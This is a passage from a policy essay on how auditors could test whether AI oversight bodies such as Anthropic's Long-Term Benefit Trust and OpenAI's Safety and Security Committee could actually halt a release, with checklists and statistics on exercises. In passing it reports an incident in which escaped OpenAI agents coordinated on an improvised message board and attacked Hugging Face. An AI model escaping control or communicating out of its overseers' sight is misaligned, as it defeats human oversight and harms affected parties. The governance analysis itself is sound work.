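| Means | Proof of money that the company cannot block | The company approves the budget each year |
| Means | A signed agreement with a law firm that does not work for the company | The body would look for one when it needed one |
| Means | A named interim manager's written consent to serve | There is only a shortlist |

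The auditor should check the dates of these papers as well as their contents. If the whole folder of draft orders dates from the week after the auditor's first letter, the body had probably not prepared before then.

An auditor can better check whether bad news reaches the body by starting from the company's records than from the body's. The auditor picks ten incidents from the company's log and finds out when the body first heard of each one, and from whom. The attack by OpenAI's escaped agents would make a good test case because many dates are public. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May 2026, weeks before the warning of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

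An auditor would record, next to each date, when the Safety and Security Committee learned of the event. It would be unfair to expect the company to have told the committee much in May, because the staff who noticed the message board did not understand what it meant. But the company could have told the committee about the warning of 27 June and the decision to resume.

The auditor should also check who would obey the body's orders, by privately asking the engineer who can stop a training run and the officer who keeps the company's register of directors. If either would call the chief executive before complying, the body needs to settle that now, in a written instruction that the company has accepted.

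### Signs that mislead

Eminent members reassure outsiders more than they should. The directors of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology did not work, included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. Shultz's grandson worked there and warned him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed the founder. Eminent people also tend to be busy, so the auditor should ask what each member did for the body last quarter.

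A body that meets every month may spend the time watching management's slides, so the number of meetings is less informative than how long its members met without management in the room and how many proposals they changed or sent back.

A long run of unanimous votes can be a bad sign. If each of five members independently dissented from one decision in five, all five would agree about a third of the time, and the chance of ten unanimous votes in a row would be about one in 70,000. A body with such a record may have had only easy cases, its members may settle their differences before they vote, or they may be following the chair. Notes that members wrote before each meeting would help to show which.

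A clean record is the weakest evidence that a body is ready. Suppose each quarter has a 1 per cent chance of a serious crisis, which a ready body would handle 73 per cent of the time and a useless body never would. Over five years, the useless body has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, because a crisis is unlikely to happen at all. The ready body has a 95 per cent chance. After five clean years, an auditor who started out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that the body is ready at only about 54 per cent.

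A body that found twelve faults in an exercise and fixed ten of them is probably better prepared than a body that found none, because the second body's exercise was most likely too easy. Journalists and other outsiders can mistake a long list of faults for a sign of failure. If legislators punish bodies for candid reports, those bodies will soon stop reporting their faults.

### What exercises can and cannot prove

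Acting on a warning takes the six steps of the earlier time budget, from detection to execution. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed

0.9⁶ ≈ 53 per cent of the time.

A body that must complete six steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, can still fail in almost half of real cases if the steps fail independently. Overall success could be as high as 90 per cent if the steps tend to fail on the same occasions, such as holiday weekends, but it falls to 40 per cent if no two ever fail together.

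Now suppose that a body has held four full exercises and passed them all. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* clean exercises in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with the record is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Exercises without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
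|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | just over 10% |
| 29 | just under 10% |

A body that fails more often than it succeeds could therefore still pass four exercises in a row. (The figure of 53 per cent appears in both calculations by coincidence, once as a success rate and once as a failure rate.) The body with six steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time would pass four in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

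Bringing the bound below 10 per cent takes 29 exercises without a failure. At one a year, everybody who took part in the first would almost certainly have left before the last. The calculation also assumes that the exercises are as hard as real crises, but exercises that members know about in advance are easier.

Tests also have to measure each step as well as overall success, because counting passes and failures does not show what the body needs to repair. A six-step process succeeds about 53 per cent of the time if every step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or if five steps succeed 98 per cent of the time and one succeeds 59 per cent of the time. Raising one step to 98 per cent increases overall success to only 58 per cent in the first case, while raising the weak step to 98 per cent in the second case increases it to 89 per cent.

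An exercise that stops at the first failure leaves the later steps untested. If each of the five steps before execution succeeds 90 per cent of the time, only 59 per cent of exercises would reach execution, so four exercises would test it about two or three times. The organiser should record the failure, supply whatever was missing and continue the exercise.

Some steps are easy to test separately. For example, somebody can ring the trustees on a random evening each month and time how long they take to form a quorum, which would give 29 results in under two and a half years. Recording the time is also more informative than recording only a pass or fail, because a body that takes 23 hours when the limit is 24 has passed with almost no margin.

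American nuclear plants already do something like this. They hold a major emergency exercise every two years. Federal assessors grade individual tasks, such as alerting the public, and can require people to repeat one that went badly.

Testing each step separately still misses faults in how the steps work together. The trustees' lawyer may be excellent at both briefing them and filing court papers, but unable to do both on the same Sunday. Separate tests also cannot prove that the whole procedure is reliable. If a procedure has six equally reliable steps, each must fail less than about 1.7 per cent of the time to keep overall failure below 10 per cent, and showing this for a single step would take 171 clean tests. An auditor can realistically hope to find faults and see them repaired, but not to certify that a body will work.

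### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee

Applying the checklist to the two AI bodies mainly shows how little outsiders know about them. In the table, "not public" means that no answer is publicly known, not that the answer is bad. The entries describe the situation in early December 2026, except those on the OpenAI committee's staff and unpublished documents, which are based on Not For Private Gain's review in September.

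| Evidence | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Last unsolicited bad news | Not public | From dismissed researchers, a letter in October 2026; from management, not public |
| Documents refused | Not public | Not public, though the chair testified that the company had not resisted the committee |
| Rights to be told | Advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model | The chair may observe the company's board meetings; one evaluator sends its full findings |
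| Vacancies | One seat in five | None publicly known |
| AI researchers | None among the four trustees | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano |
| Staff and hours | Not public | Members are part-time; no publicly known staff |
| Exercises | Not public | Not public |
| Rules | Trust agreement published in October 2026 | Powers summarised in the 2025 memorandum; the contract behind them is not public |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial stake; trustees choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic | Kolter and Christiano vote only on the Foundation's board; most of that board also directs the company |
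| Who would obey | Not public | The company accepted two requests for delay; no known order against its wishes |
| Draft orders, funds and lawyers | Not public | Not public |
| Person ready to take over or carry out a halt | Not public | Not public |

There is more evidence that OpenAI's committee works. It has asked for delays and got them, and two of its members can read a safety evaluation without help. Based on public information, it seems more likely than the other body to notice a problem and take a modest step in response. It is much less certain that its part-time members, with no known staff, could force an unwilling company to halt.

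Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the framework did not mention that the committee can stop a release. An employee who checked it on the day of a disputed launch would not have learned about this power. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

The trust is more independent of the company's business, and outsiders can now read its rules. But Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, and that expertise is hard to see in the current four. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a body may be suited to choosing directors, but it is the wrong sort to decide whether to approve a Risk Report, unless the trustees have technical help that outsiders don't know about.

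Auditors should also ask what "in consultation with Anthropic" means in Anthropic's announcement of Richard Fontaine's appointment. The phrase could mean anything from a courtesy call to an effective veto. The trust could settle this by saying whether the company has ever objected to a candidate and, if so, what happened next.

On means, the public evidence about both bodies is blank. Nobody outside can tell whether either could carry out a contested decision this weekend.

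### What each could disclose safely

Most of the missing answers are dates and numbers that would not help a hacker or a rival developer. Both bodies could publish how many hours their members and staff worked, when they last held an exercise, how many faults it revealed and how many they have since fixed. They could say that draft orders exist and when a lawyer last checked them. They could confirm that an interim manager has agreed to serve while withholding the name, since publishing it would only invite pressure on that person. Exercise scenarios, test thresholds and the details of how a model escaped should stay private.

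Anthropic could add this to a report that it already publishes. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), the first of a promised annual series, ends with a commentary by the trust, where a page of figures would fit. Commercial confidentiality is not a convincing reason to refuse, because the number of hours a trustee worked is surely less sensitive than the financing terms that Anthropic has already disclosed. The 33 exhibits filed with its prospectus revealed the 9 per cent interest on $42 billion of notes that finance its chips, as reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

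Publishing a trust's founding document is also fairly normal. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, publishes its trust agreement, including a deed of amendment with a signature page for Meta's consent (Oversight Board, 2023), so readers can see that the company had a part in changing the rules. Anthropic's trust took longer, and Bilanz could still call it opaque on 22 October 2026, four days before the prospectus appeared.

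OpenAI has more to publish because the documents that define its committee's power are still private. Not For Private Gain asks for the contract language that defines a "safety and security" matter, the board's written consent setting out the committee's authority, and specific figures for the committee's money, staff and access to technology. It also asks how the committee learned of the Hugging Face incident and whether the committee's rights would survive a stock market flotation. None of this would expose a weakness in a model. Once the two models that the committee delayed are on the market, the company could also name them and say how long they were delayed. These answers belong in the annual report on its mission that OpenAI owes the public, the first of which is due around the end of October 2026.

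### What the White House accord's auditors will cover

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, which President Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers:

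1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The auditors therefore review the companies' safety work but not the bodies that oversee it. The board committee receives the audit, but the accord does not provide for an audit of the committee itself. Anthropic's trust is not a committee of the board and has no role in the four layers. OpenAI might name its Safety and Security Committee as the independent committee, which would at least get the audit to a body that can halt a release. But that committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and it is unclear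 whether it would qualify under the accord.

The standards due in January have the same limit. They concern technical controls, so a company could meet them in full while its trustees had no lawyer, no money and an empty seat. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must also form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by the end of December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a committee meeting to review compliance.

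The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December and receives its first report two years later will have done what it promised. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but she is right about the omission. One of her examples is a firm that assesses controls it helped to design, which the accord does not rule out.

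### Who should test the oversight bodies

The accord's auditors could do part of the job if companies widened their contracts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats governance as a proper subject for audit, alongside models and the systems built around them. An internal or external auditor working for the company could check the company's side of the relationship, including whether reports reached the trustees on time and whether an order to stop a training run would work.

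Such an auditor should not test the body's own preparations. If it did, the company would have a list of its overseer's weaknesses, such as how long the legal fund would last, and the two might be in dispute a month later. The body should hire its own tester, receive the report first and publish the number of faults. The tester needs to know corporate law and crisis management at least as well as AI, so an embedded evaluator is the wrong choice for most of the checklist. Embedded evaluators could still test the information steps by sending a harmless practice warning and timing how long it takes to arrive.

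A tester paid by the body may be reluctant to embarrass it, so a public official should occasionally repeat the tests. California's attorney general is well placed to do this for OpenAI, whose leaders must meet with the office regularly. But the office's right to bill the OpenAI Foundation for experts may apply only to proposed changes in the company's structure. No official has a comparable arrangement with Anthropic's trust.

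Congress could close that gap by adding a short clause to any of the bills now before it. The clause would require a developer that cites an independent body as a safeguard to publish the answers to the checklist every year, confirmed by an outside tester. Companies would have to show that the bodies they advertise could act, but the clause need not require them to create one. A journalist cannot compel answers, but can send both bodies the same questions each year and report which questions each declined to answer.
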